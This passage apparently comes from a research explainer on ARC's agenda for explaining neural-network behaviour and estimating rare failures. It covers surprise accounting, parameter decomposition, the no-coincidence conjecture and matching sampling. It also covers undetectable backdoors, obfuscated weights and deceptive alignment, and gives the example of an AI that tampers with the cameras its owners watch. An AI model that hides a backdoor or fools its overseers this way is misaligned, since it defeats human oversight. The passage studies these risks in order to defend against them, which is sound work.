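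A less arbitrary reference class might be the range of networks that the training procedure tends to produce. *Does Compression Imply Generalization* (2026) proves a limit on the description length of a trained network's weights relative to that range. However, surprise accounting needs the description length of statements about the weights, which this result does not cover.

The same difficulty arises outside ARC's work. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare standards from the philosophy of science and note that different measures of simplicity can rank the same explanations differently. These measures include the number of things an explanation refers to, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. They also define a score for how hard an explanation is to vary, which is the logarithm of its accuracy, minus its complexity.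 When both terms are in bits, this score is the negative of total surprise, and it also depends on the choice of complexity measure.

### Searching by gradient descent

ARC's software could tune an explanation's adjustable parts, or free parameters, to lower the total surprise. In the circuit, the free parameters are the choices between "same" and "different". Gradient descent works by changing quantities gradually, so a program might replace each choice with a number between −1 and 1. For a real network, ARC suggests a model of the activations, such as a variational autoencoder, which learns to generate realistic examples from a few random numbers. The weights of this second network would be the free parameters.

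The circuit shows why such a search could get stuck. Suppose the program finds the pattern of ANDs and ORs before the pattern of NOTs. Without the NOTs, nothing indicates whether the two halves agree or disagree, so the chance of a TRUE output stays at 0.75. The total rises by 7 bits, from 107.25 to 114.25, so a search that accepts only improvements would reject the pattern, even though it belongs to the best explanation.

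The program also needs a phenomenon to explain. For the circuit, someone had already checked all 256 cases, but nobody can check every input to a language model. When a reader raised this, Hilton suggested starting from a statement that sampling supports, such as "the model does this bad thing less than once in a million inputs". The program would look for the best explanation of that statement, then use it to work out how rare the bad behaviour is. For example, the best explanation of why the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs is probably still the 23-bit one, which shows that the circuit outputs TRUE on all of them.

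This works if the reason for good behaviour on the sample is also the reason for good behaviour elsewhere. It could fail for the catastrophe detector with a hidden common cause. Describing the common cause would add bits to the total, and if the cause never occurred in the sample, the description would remove none, so the explanation with the lowest total would omit it. Hilton's second suggestion might help. The program would first explain the model's overall performance, which should require a detailed account of how the model works, and then adjust the explanation to focus on rare events. He added that, for events too rare to sample, ARC was considering objectives other than surprise accounting.

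The opposite risk is wasted effort, since explaining everything a large model does is probably too hard. ARC wants a score that rewards a better explanation only where the improvement is relevant to the behaviour in question, such as a potential catastrophe.

### Splitting weights into components

The closest thing to such a search in practice is parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original, with only a few in use on any one input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, derive their method from MDL. Their ideal score for one input is the sum, over the components in use, of

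log₂ *C* + *α* × rank

Here *C* is the number of components, so identifying one takes log₂ *C* bits. A component's rank measures its complexity. A component of rank 1 responds to a single pattern in one layer's input and adds a single pattern to that layer's output. Each unit of rank adds *α* bits. With 1,024 components and *α* = 8, two components of rank 1 take 2 × (10 + 8) = 36 bits. If the two are always used together, merging them into one component of rank 2 reduces this to 10 + 16 = 26 bits. The researchers choose *α*, and their choice affects the result much as a reference class does. If *α* is 0, everything merges back into the original network, and if *α* is very large, every component has rank 1.

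Gradient descent can't minimise this score directly, because the ranks and number of components change in jumps. Braun and colleagues instead trained on smooth substitutes, which are not measured in bits, and recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models with small errors. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) changed how to find the components in use, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes the result as more practical. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then decomposed a language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 rank-1 pieces remained active, and the model used an average of 205 of them at each position in a text. The training objective has five terms, which the researchers weight by hand. One term penalises pieces that are used often, partly because specifying them precisely enough takes more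 bits.

Unlike total surprise, the ideal score counts the bits needed to name the components that an input uses, but not the bits needed to describe the components themselves. Someone could therefore create a separate component for each training example that gives the right output on that example alone. With a million examples, naming the right component would take only about 20 bits. Bushnaq and colleagues describe such a decomposition as a giant lookup table that doesn't explain anything about how the network works. Surprise accounting would penalize the table by counting the bits in its contents. Bushnaq and colleagues instead require the output to stay the same when any combination of unused components is removed, and they train against an adversary that looks for the most damaging combination.

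The language model's decomposition only partly meets this requirement. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of output probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 adversary steps and 40.2 after 320. They don't aim for complete robustness, because an adversary can also exploit harmless noise, but they think much more robustness is achievable.

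*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) decomposes only the mechanisms that a network uses on a chosen set of data. This saves computation and comes close to the selective effort that ARC wants. It still requires examples of the relevant inputs, which may not exist for a rare catastrophe.

Bushnaq and colleagues say that they lack a principled, general measure of how simple a component is, so their work does not give surprise accounting the measure it still needs. A checker also could not use their diagrams alone. The diagrams show how strongly one piece of the network influences another on a given input, but computing the output still requires running the original network.

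## The conjecture that explanations can match random sampling

A program can find a good explanation only if one exists. ARC expects that one always does, because it believes that striking regularities in mathematics have reasons. *What makes mathematicians believe unproved mathematical statements* (Gowers, 2023) argues for the no-coincidence principle, which is that if a surprising mathematical statement is true, there must be a reason for it, at least when the statement is natural. For example, if 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, mathematicians would expect someone to find an explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

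The no-coincidence principle is different from expecting patterns to continue. If 11% of the first million digits were 3s, someone reasoning by induction would expect about 11% of the next million to be 3s. The principle implies only that the excess has a reason, which might or might not apply to later digits.

### A version about reversible circuits

Nobody can prove or refute the principle while "reason" is so vague. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* therefore proposes an exact version for one kind of circuit. The gates in a reversible circuit never turn two different inputs into the same output, so the circuit's input can always be worked out from its output. For a reversible circuit with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits, the coincidence, called P, is that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros.

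With *n* = 20, the circuit has 60 input bits, and 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) of its inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs like a random shuffle, each of these has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing an output that ends in 20 zeros. We would expect about a million such outputs. The chance of none is

(1 − 2⁻²⁰)^(2⁴⁰) ≈ e^(−2²⁰) ≈ 10^(−455,000)

ARC suggests random circuits with *n*² layers of *n* gates, where each gate is one of the 40,320 reversible functions of three bits. For *n* = 20 there are fewer than 10^70,000 such circuits, so we should not expect any to have property P by chance. Some do have it, such as the circuit that flips every bit, which has P for the obvious reason that it turns 20 final zeros into 20 final ones.

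The conjecture is that there is a checker *V* that takes a circuit and an explanation π, runs in polynomial time (no longer than some fixed power of the circuit's size), and has two properties:

- For every circuit with property P, some π of polynomial length makes *V* accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes *V* accept.

A circuit that *V* accepts may still lack property P. Suppose a circuit leaves its first *n* bits alone and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern. Such a circuit has about a 37% chance of having property P. *V* has to accept every circuit that has P, and the unchanged bits may be the only structure to point out, so *V* will also accept similar circuits that lack P.

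The 99% is essential because if *V* had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. This is roughly the claim that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists think this is false, and so does ARC. Hilton explains that the 99% lets *V* accept any circuit that looks unusual, such as one with odd proportions of different gates, without establishing whether it has property P.

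ARC tried simpler versions of the conjecture first. One concerned ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input, but *V* could recognise most of these without an explanation by trying a few random inputs. Many deep random circuits also give the same output for every input, so always getting 1 would not be a coincidence. ARC proved another version, about random networks of points and lines that contain far more triangles than expected, but Hilton considers the result relatively uninteresting because the setting is not rich enough.

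### Neither proved nor refuted

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation of the conjecture about reversible circuits. ARC thinks that if the conjecture is true, it probably cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to show that no circuit has property P by luck. Someone might still find a *V* that very probably works. An ARC researcher wrote in the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle* that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

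There is little direct evidence for the conjecture. Neyman reports that when ARC randomly sampled small circuits with property P, it was immediately clear from looking at them why they had it. This may not hold for large circuits. *Incompressibility and spectral gaps of random circuits* (2024) proves that a long random reversible circuit on *n* bits with *L* gates almost never has an equivalent with fewer than about *L*/(*n*³ log *n*) gates. That fits the idea that random circuits contain little structure, but the bound is too weak to be informative for circuits as short as those ARC suggests.

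A refutation also looks difficult. A reader of ARC's post pointed out that a counterexample would have to be an infinite family of circuits that all have property P but need ever longer explanations. But a proof that they all have property P would serve as a short explanation for each. Neyman replied that someone could still show that every *V* fails on some circuit without identifying the circuit. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under one extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Under that assumption, refuting one of these stronger versions would also refute the original.

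Another reader objected that many facts about simple programs are true for no reason, such as the fact that some arbitrary program stops after exactly 100 steps. ARC answers by counting the bits needed to pick out a statement. Ten bits can pick out any of 1,024 statements, and if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck. ARC expects a reason only when a coincidence is far too unlikely to be explained by the choice of statement. Property P meets this standard because it is too unlikely for any circuit to have it by luck.

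The conjecture concerns one property of one kind of circuit, so proving it would not show that neural networks have usable explanations. But a trained network is also surprising, because it predicts far better than a network with random weights. ARC says that if the conjecture were refuted, it might lose faith that networks can be explained and change direction.

### The matching sampling principle

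A developer cannot learn how often a network fails from a checker that only accepts or rejects. In November 2025, ARC published the matching sampling principle, a conjecture about numerical estimates. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton states it informally: if random sampling can estimate a mathematical quantity, some mechanistic algorithm should be able to estimate it just as well, though the algorithm may need someone to point out the relevant structure.

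ARC's first attempt at a precise statement concerns a network *M* with weights θ and an input *x* made of random bits. (Such inputs need not be meaningless, because *M* can begin with a generator that turns random bits into, say, pictures of animals.) For every network design there is an estimator G, and for every choice of weights there is an explanation π no longer than a constant times the number of weights. For every tolerance ε above 0, G then meets three conditions:

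- It takes at most a constant times as long as running the network 1/ε² times.
- Its squared error is at most ε² × Var[*M*(*x*)], where Var is the variance.
- It is mechanistic.

The estimate's squared error can be at most the average squared error of sampling with 1/ε² runs. For example, ε = 0.01 allows G about as much time as 10,000 runs. If the network outputs 0 and 1 equally often, the variance is 0.25, so the estimate can be off by at most 0.005.

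This version fails because π can contain the answer. The network's average output is a single number, which easily fits within the length limit, and G could print it without using any facts about how the network works.

ARC's repair is to give the network a second input, a context *c*. For example, *c* could be the opening of a document and *x* the random choices that complete it. Someone fixes π first and then draws *c* at random, and G has to estimate the average output over *x* for that *c*. The condition on accuracy becomes

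E_c[ (G(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_x[*M*(*c*, *x*)])² ] ≤ ε² × E_c[ Var_x[*M*(*c*, *x*)] ]

Here E_c is an average over contexts, and E_x and Var_x are the average and variance over *x* for one context. The repair needs long contexts so that an explanation cannot simply list the answers. A context of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values, so even an explanation as large as a modern language model could not list an answer for each. A context of 10 bits has only 1,024 values, and a list of answers might well fit in the explanation.

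The condition applies only on average over contexts. ARC could not require accuracy for every *c*, because *c* might encode an arbitrary computer program, which π, being fixed beforehand, could not explain. This makes the guarantee weaker than sampling's. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the average variance is also 0.01, so the limit on the average squared error is 10⁻⁶. An estimator that is exact in all contexts except one in a million, where it is off by 0.5, has an average squared error of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ and meets the condition. An estimate from 10,000 sampled inputs in that context would rarely be off by more than 0.01. The difference matters to a developer who fears that a model is dangerous only in a few unusual contexts.

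The principle has several special cases and variants:

- The weights can go into *c*, with θ left empty. The principle is then about networks with random weights and needs no explanation. *M* can be a wide MLP, for example, and *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports success in that case.
- *M* can be a universal computer that runs any program θ for up to a million steps. An estimator for this case would work for every network design, because any network can be rewritten as a program.
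- The program can instead go into *c*. G then receives no explanation and has to find the program's structure by itself as its time limit grows. ARC calls this version "arguably bold".
- ε can be dropped from the statement by setting it to 1 and replacing the network with one that averages *m* runs. This is almost equivalent, but the same G has to work for every *m*.

### What counts as mechanistic

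Random sampling meets the conditions on time and accuracy, at least on average, without using an explanation. So the principle is interesting only because it also requires G to be mechanistic. In a 2026 post, ARC describes being mechanistic as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

Suppose that π contains only a rough argument that a network's average output is 0. G then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the output is 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic G should return 100/2ⁿ, which for 100-bit inputs is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹. It counts the 100 observed outputs as 1 and keeps the estimate of 0 for the rest, because π contains nothing that connects the two groups. If the network outputs 1 on every input, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, but G cannot return 1 until it receives that explanation.

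ARC's other example comes from number theory. The Liouville function is +1 for a number with an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 otherwise. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, so its value is −1. The task is to estimate the function's average over the numbers up to 2³⁰, which is about a billion. Suppose we sample 1,000 of them at random and get +1 for 530 and −1 for 470. The estimate is then (530 − 470)/1,000 = 0.06.

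A mechanistic estimator could start from the assumption that the two values are equally common and that each number's value is unrelated to the others. The 1,000 results then don't affect its estimate for the remaining numbers, which is still 0 on average. Its overall estimate is 60/2³⁰, or about 0.00000006. Mathematicians have proved that the two values are equally common in the long run, so this is much closer to the truth. But if 60% of the values had been +1, sampling would have revealed this quickly, while the mechanistic estimate would have stayed near 0 until the estimator had tried a large share of the numbers. ARC claims that some argument would then explain the imbalance, and that G could use it.

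The estimator may choose at random which numbers to try, as long as it does not assume that the untried numbers resemble them. The rule also covers parts of a network, so if two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator may not assume that they are correlated in general. The aim is to avoid relying on how something behaved in tests when it might behave differently elsewhere. The estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ for the three-condition catastrophe detector is therefore only partly mechanistic, because it uses deduction to justify multiplying the three rates but sampling to measure each one.

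ARC makes an exception for facts about the world. No analysis of a network's weights can determine how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice, so someone has to observe it. The same is true of patterns such as "Obama" following "Barack", which ARC expects an explanation of a language model to contain. ARC considers it safe to learn such facts from samples because training optimises the weights to look good to the people testing a model, but nobody has optimised the world that way. This reasoning would not apply to data that an attacker has tampered with.

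ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Hilton says that ARC can now classify most methods with confidence, but that others do not yet have a definition they could use to check its judgement. Without one, nobody can prove or refute the matching sampling principle in general. If someone showed that no mechanistic estimator could match sampling on some network, ARC could reply that the definition used was too narrow. A critic could likewise say that a successful estimator implicitly relied on sampling. People can still test a particular estimator's speed and accuracy, though they may disagree about whether it is mechanistic.

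### How structure could replace samples

ARC believes the principle because it thinks any gap between a simple estimate and the truth must come either from structure, which π can describe, or from chance, which G can handle by checking cases. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple argument suggests an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs.

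The difference might arise because parts of the circuit share inputs. For example, "(*a* and *b*) and (*b* and *c*)" is true for 1/8 of inputs, but an estimate that treats the two brackets as independent gives 1/16. An explanation can include the fact that both brackets use *b*, and G can then correct the estimate without running the circuit.

Alternatively, only the first 10 bits might affect the output, and the circuit might output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations for no further reason. The explanation is then that only those 10 bits matter, and G gets the exact answer by checking all 1,024 combinations.

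If G has time to run only 512 combinations, it counts the rest as half 1s and half 0s. For a typical circuit of this kind, its estimate is then off by about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for sampling with the same number of runs. G's advantage is smallest at 512 runs. With only 10 runs, G is off by about 1.6 percentage points and sampling by about 16. G does well because it is given the complete explanation, including the fact that the 1,024 results have no pattern. If they did have a pattern, assuming there was none could make G less accurate than sampling.

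Compression might provide a way to prove the principle. ARC would first look for an estimator that needs no explanation and works for any program that cannot be made much shorter. For other programs, π would be a shorter program that quickly rebuilds the original, and G would apply the same estimator to π. ARC hopes that any structure that could make the estimator inaccurate would also let the program be shortened.

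ARC's 2026 post uses the network AlphaZero to show why the speed of rebuilding matters. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, so the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a list of random choices are enough to recreate it. This description is short, but using it means training the network again. ARC suggests that an explanation might need a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

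### Explaining a network during training

The main version of the principle implies that an explanation exists for any weights, but not that anyone can find it. ARC therefore has a "train and explain" version, in which a second algorithm, the explainer, produces π while the network trains. The explainer receives the same random choices as the training algorithm, including the starting weights and the order of the training examples, so it can follow every step of training. Its running time may be at most a constant multiple of the training time. G has to match sampling on average over both contexts and training runs.

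The explainer would record each piece of structure as training adds it. This may be much easier than recovering the structure from the finished weights, which ARC thinks may be infeasible for cryptographic reasons. If explaining a network takes as long as training it, the total time doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. The formal statement would also allow a constant of 100. It also does not require G to check that π is true.

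The main version of the conjecture is the special case in which training and explaining both have unlimited computing power. Training could then pick the worst possible weights, and the explainer could pick the most helpful π. Developers need the version with limited computing power, but there is much less evidence for it. ARC wrote in 2026 that it did not fully understand even one non-trivial problem in which structure has to be found and turned into an explanation.

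### From matching sampling to beating it

A developer who wants to rule out rare catastrophes needs an estimator that does much better than sampling. ARC hopes that a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling for all weights will do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, including trained ones, although the principle as stated does not imply this.

If a network fails with probability *p*, the variance of its output is slightly less than *p*. An estimator that always returns 0 has a squared error of *p*². This is within the limit of ε²*p* when *p* is smaller than ε², which is when we expect fewer than one failure in 1/ε² runs. So when failures are too rare for sampling to find, an estimate of 0 is accurate enough to satisfy the principle. For a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁸ and a budget of a million runs, the estimate may be off by 10⁻¹², a million times the true rate.

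The requirement that the same π work for every ε gives some support to ARC's hope. With a budget far above 10¹⁸ runs, an estimate of 0 is no longer accurate enough, and if the inputs are long, G still cannot check them all. The explanation must then contain whatever information about the failures G needs. For the catastrophe detector, that could be the three conditions and their independence, which are enough to make an estimate with little computation.

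However, one favourable example does not establish the general claim. An explanation might contain the right facts in a form that G can use only after an enormous amount of computation. The principle would still hold, but G would be no help with a realistic amount of computation. ARC expects its algorithms to beat random sampling, not only match it, and says they should do much better on trained networks than the worst-case guarantees it can prove.

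Structure is also hardest to find in trained networks. Hilton said in his talk that ARC had not demonstrated the principle for realistic transformers, because a mechanistic algorithm would have to find and use all the structure created by training. ARC began with networks with random weights because they have almost no structure.

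## Why explanations of trained networks may be impossible to find

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has long regarded finding explanations as the riskiest part of its plan. Its early post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the work into three tasks: define formally what an explanation is, find a specific enough explanation for each important behaviour, and check whether a particular instance of the behaviour happens for the reason the explanation gives. The author expected progress on the first and third tasks, but had no simple argument that the second was feasible and called it "a natural candidate for the main technical risk".

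### Weights that hide what they compute

An obfuscator rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. Cryptographers have a precise standard for this, called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, and one of them is obfuscated, no efficient algorithm should be able to tell which one it was. Cryptographers constructed such an obfuscator in 2021 from well-studied assumptions about which problems are hard, as Christiano, Hilton and colleagues note in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). A neural network can imitate any circuit, so somebody could obfuscate a network in the same way.

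Methods related to scrambling can hide a difference in a network's answers as well as how it reaches them. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a network for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key, which lets it slightly alter any application so that the network approves it. For two simple kinds of network, including one with a single hidden layer of ReLUs, they proved that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even given all the weights and the training data. The proofs assume that certain well-known problems are hard to solve.

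The bank might still hope to catch an altered application when it arrives. Christiano and colleagues study this easier task as a game. The attacker chooses a function *f* that outputs 0 or 1. The trigger is then drawn at random from the inputs, and the attacker chooses a second function *g*, which must differ from *f* on the trigger but can differ on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either *f* with an ordinary random input or *g* with the trigger, and has to say which, with a half chance of being right by guessing.

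A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible a family of functions is, and for neural networks it is similar to the number of weights. With a billion weights, *f* and *g* would have to differ on far fewer than one input in a billion. ARC's summary of the paper, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, argues that this assumption is reasonable, because a model that misbehaved more often would do so during training and be corrected. To win, the defender trains several new models on the suspect model's outputs and lets them vote on the right answer. ARC doubts that this strategy would work against deceptive alignment, since a similar training process produced the deceptive model.

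Christiano and colleagues proved that, given indistinguishability obfuscation and one other standard assumption, an attacker can choose circuits *f* and *g* that differ on a single input so that a defender limited to polynomial time does only negligibly better than guessing. A fast program that could always tell from a network's weights when an unusual mechanism produced an output would win this game. So if the assumptions are true, no fast program can do that for every network.

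An explanation can still exist. Whoever scrambled a circuit could hand over the original and the random numbers used to scramble it. A checker could then repeat the scrambling and confirm that the result matches. This explanation is short and complete, but nobody else can find it.

The theorem also describes a worst case. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise. ARC finds it much more plausible that training obfuscates networks in a looser sense, since people still fail to understand most trained networks.

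A fast defence can exist for simpler functions. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches an endpoint, which holds the answer. If the input bits are random, only about one input in a billion reaches any particular endpoint 30 checks deep. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, at most about one input in a million needs 30 or more checks.

Suppose *f* and *g* are two such trees and differ on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. The trees give different answers on every input that follows the trigger's path in both. These inputs can make up at most one in 2⁶⁰ of all inputs only if the two paths contain at least 60 questions in total. The path in *f* almost certainly has fewer than 30, so the path in *g* has more than 30. The defender can count the questions and raise the alarm at 30, and will be wrong at most about once in a million games.

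Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it depends on how the tree computed its answer. The defence doesn't extend easily to other functions. Thomas Read found a logical formula and an altered version of it whose outputs differ on just one input. Every gate in the altered version still receives each possible pattern of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so a checker that looked for rare patterns one gate at a time would find none. Rewriting the altered formula in an equivalent form exposes the rare event, but the checker would need a way to find the right form.

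### Watching the network learn

ARC proposes to deal with obfuscation through a "train and explain" approach, in which the explainer follows the network's training. In ARC's example, a model learns that a chemical makes refrigerators work better but ruins the ozone layer, and its developers don't know this. An estimate of the risk of catastrophe that left this fact out would be too low, so the explainer would have to collect such facts as the model learned them. ARC accepts that this amounts, very loosely, to training a second model that is inherently honest.

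The backdoor paper gives some support, though only by analogy, for watching a network train. The attacker in the proof uses a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily detect the trigger. Watching training might likewise reveal information that is hard to find in the network's final weights. Christiano and colleagues proved nothing about defenders who can watch training, and suggested the question for further research.

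The plan also requires access to training from the beginning. David Matolcsi was a theoretical researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025, and left because he had become very sceptical. In a series of posts about the obstacles to ARC's plans, which ARC's blog introduces, he asks what ARC could do if a company no longer trained models from scratch and only refined a base model from 2024. As he understood ARC's position, this could be fatal to the plan, and ARC might have to ask the company to start again. Anyone who has only a finished model, such as a customer who downloads the weights, faces a similar problem.

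Even full access may not be enough if the trainer is dishonest. In the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, the trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and cheats only in how it picks the supposedly random numbers that the procedure uses. The backdoor remains undetectable even to an observer who sees those numbers and follows every step of training.

To prevent this, the observer could supply the random numbers, or the company could prove that it had sampled them properly. A group of servers could also generate the numbers jointly, as long as at least one server was honest. But these remedies work only if the company provides just the computing power for a standard procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open what to do when the company also provides the expertise. They conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume the risk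 of a backdoor.

ARC's answer is therefore most useful to a developer who trusts its own staff and equipment but worries about what training has produced, because nobody has chosen the random numbers to conceal anything. A regulator who distrusts the developer would need to observe the training process and control part of it.

### Facts with no explanation inside the network

Watching training doesn't determine which facts need an explanation. ARC lets an explanation take some patterns in the data as given, such as "Obama" following "Barack". Matolcsi calls these patterns empirical regularities, and thought they were where the project was most likely to fail. If a program may accept some patterns without explanation, it might also accept that the model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to. A deceptively aligned model would show the same pattern in tests, so a program that accepted the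 pattern without explanation couldn't distinguish that model from an aligned one.

When Matolcsi worked there, ARC wanted to score how important each thing was to explain, rather than draw a sharp line between the two. It also wanted to limit the search for explanations to a budget, set as a share of the computation used for training. The search would have to find explanations for everything that could hide deception before the budget ran out, a problem called capacity allocation.

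Matolcsi gives the example of a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not connected the two. By most standards, an explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better than one that listed them separately. But a search that rewarded such connections could use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model does not have, and never find the reasons for the model's good behaviour. ARC could restrict the search to what the model itself understands, but Matolcsi doubts that "what the model understands" has a clear meaning, especially for a tiny network that just finds the position of the second-largest number in a list.

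The order of training adds to the difficulty. Developers first train a language model to predict text and only later train it for particular purposes. The explainer would have to start in the first stage and explain the model's abilities generally enough that the explanation could be adapted to whatever behaviour turned out to matter. A catastrophe detector would give the search a target, since the explainer could work backwards from the detector's output to the relevant parts of the model. Matolcsi knew of no method for working backwards in this way.

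One defence of the plan was that gradient descent already solves a similar problem. A language model can't memorise every fact about falling objects, yet training leads it to store some facts separately and derive others, without anyone specifying which. A search for explanations might do the same if it were scored correctly. Deception depends on internal reasoning, so on this view there would be no reason for the search to treat good behaviour as a basic fact. A critic in the discussion replied that training only has to keep what helps performance. The explainer has a harder job because it must reliably explain scheming even when doing so neither helps account for the model's performance nor simplifies the explanation, while not spending effort on everything else that is irrelevant to performance.

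When Matolcsi wrote, ARC expected to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as the rule of thumb that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC agreed that this was worrying, because the same reasoning might let a program accept without explanation that a model tells the truth. ARC now intends to explain everything in a purely computational system. The rules of chess, the model and a particular opponent determine how much losing a queen lowers the model's chance of winning, so a mechanistic estimator should be able to predict the drop more accurately than someone who measures it by playing out a number of games. Only facts about data from an unknown source have to come from observation.

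The new answer also changes what the explanation must contain. A network with a trillion weights would have a single explanation of roughly the same size, which would cover all its learned structure and serve for any typical question. Nobody would have to decide in advance which behaviours deserve an explanation. A very specific question that takes *n* bits to describe might need another *n* bits of advice. The explanation would leave out details without structure, which the estimator would handle by computing for longer.

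The software would still favour simple facts about the data. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple enough to represent with a tiny set of weights. But the claim "model *M* always behaves well when asked" would be about as complicated as *M* itself if it were used as a fact about the data. The researcher therefore expects the software to learn many simple facts and derive the model's behaviour from them.

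This position is easier to test than the old one. If ARC cannot explain a network that works in a closed setting, such as a Python interpreter, it can no longer blame the failure on an empirical regularity. But the researcher answered Matolcsi's objection by promising to solve a harder problem, and admitted that the changes make the agenda "look a lot more ambitious".

Part of the problem of allocating capacity also remains, because the software must still select which facts about the data to learn. The researcher suggests learning whatever is needed to predict the model's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. That should include at least everything the model could have learned about its environment. ARC plans to test this once it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

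### Tools, people and successor systems

Many AI systems run code, search the web and talk to people. Explaining why such a system succeeds at a task also requires explaining why the Python interpreter works or what is on the internet, and the weights can't contain all of that. While Matolcsi was at ARC, ARC concluded that an explanation needs to contain only as much about these things as the model has learned. Matolcsi could not see how this fitted with ARC's aim of explaining what really happens. A model's knowledge of a tool may explain how the model uses it, but not whether the tool works.

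According to the 2026 reply, the aim is still to explain real success. The explanation would include facts about the environment, for example that a calculator returns accurate results. Software would learn these facts by prediction, much as machine-learning models do. The estimate would then depend on the facts remaining true wherever people use the model, which analysing the weights cannot guarantee.

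Other agents cause a different problem, because we can explain what they achieve without knowing how they do it. For example, most of us explain the food in a shop by saying that the employees are competent and that stocking the shelves is their job. ARC often uses the example of an AI that guards a diamond while the diamond's owners watch through cameras. The explanation that the AI is competent and its goal is for the cameras to show a diamond fits equally well whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras.

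A checker could avoid this by analysing how the AI chooses its actions. But if the AI hires people or designs another AI, the explanation may have to rely on the goals and competence of those people or that AI, which raises the same doubt. Matolcsi never found out how much of this kind of explanation ARC would allow.

The researcher who replied in 2026 agreed that the problem is real. If an AI builds another AI, both people and the AI that built it will be uncertain whether the new one is aligned. ARC hopes to give AIs that do research the same alignment techniques it gives human researchers, but the researcher said that the agenda does not guarantee that all future systems will be aligned. Each successor would need its own explanation, probably with an explainer present from the start of its training. If a model went on learning after release, its explanation would have to be updated as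 it changed.

### Christiano's odds

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, describes the agenda as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he considers very likely. Matolcsi is more doubtful and gives the Hadamard conjecture as a possible counterexample. It states that for every multiple of four there is a square table with that many rows, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC looked for a simple argument for it without success. Matolcsi said in 2025 that ARC was more or less committed to believing that the conjecture was false or that everyone had missed a simple explanation.

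Christiano's second bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, and he gives this less than even odds. He points out that mathematicians have found thousands of phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complex behaviour, so perhaps it can find the explanations too. The history of mathematics is limited evidence, because mathematicians tend to work where there is structure they can use. Obfuscation also shows that the bet can fail when the explainer sees only the finished circuit, because a circuit can be scrambled quickly but not feasibly unscrambled. The bet is more plausible when the explainer follows the whole of training.

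Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes ARC's researchers obsolete. To succeed, ARC would have to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, with methods that work for models trained on real-world data. The estimates would also have to be as good as ARC wants, including on questions that sampling cannot feasibly answer. Matolcsi recalled that his colleagues usually gave the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance, while he put it at roughly zero.

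Christiano thinks a 10% chance is worth pursuing because the alternatives may also fail. He thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. In November, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's summary of their interview, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he thought that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

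Because the bet is now specific enough to test, Christiano sees a significant probability that, if the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is going to fail, it will find out within 6 to 12 months, between February and August 2027. In June, ARC said that it needs simple examples in which it can identify structure and turn it into an explanation, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag". By mid-November, it had posted nothing newer on its blog.

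## Experiments with machine-checked bounds on small trained networks

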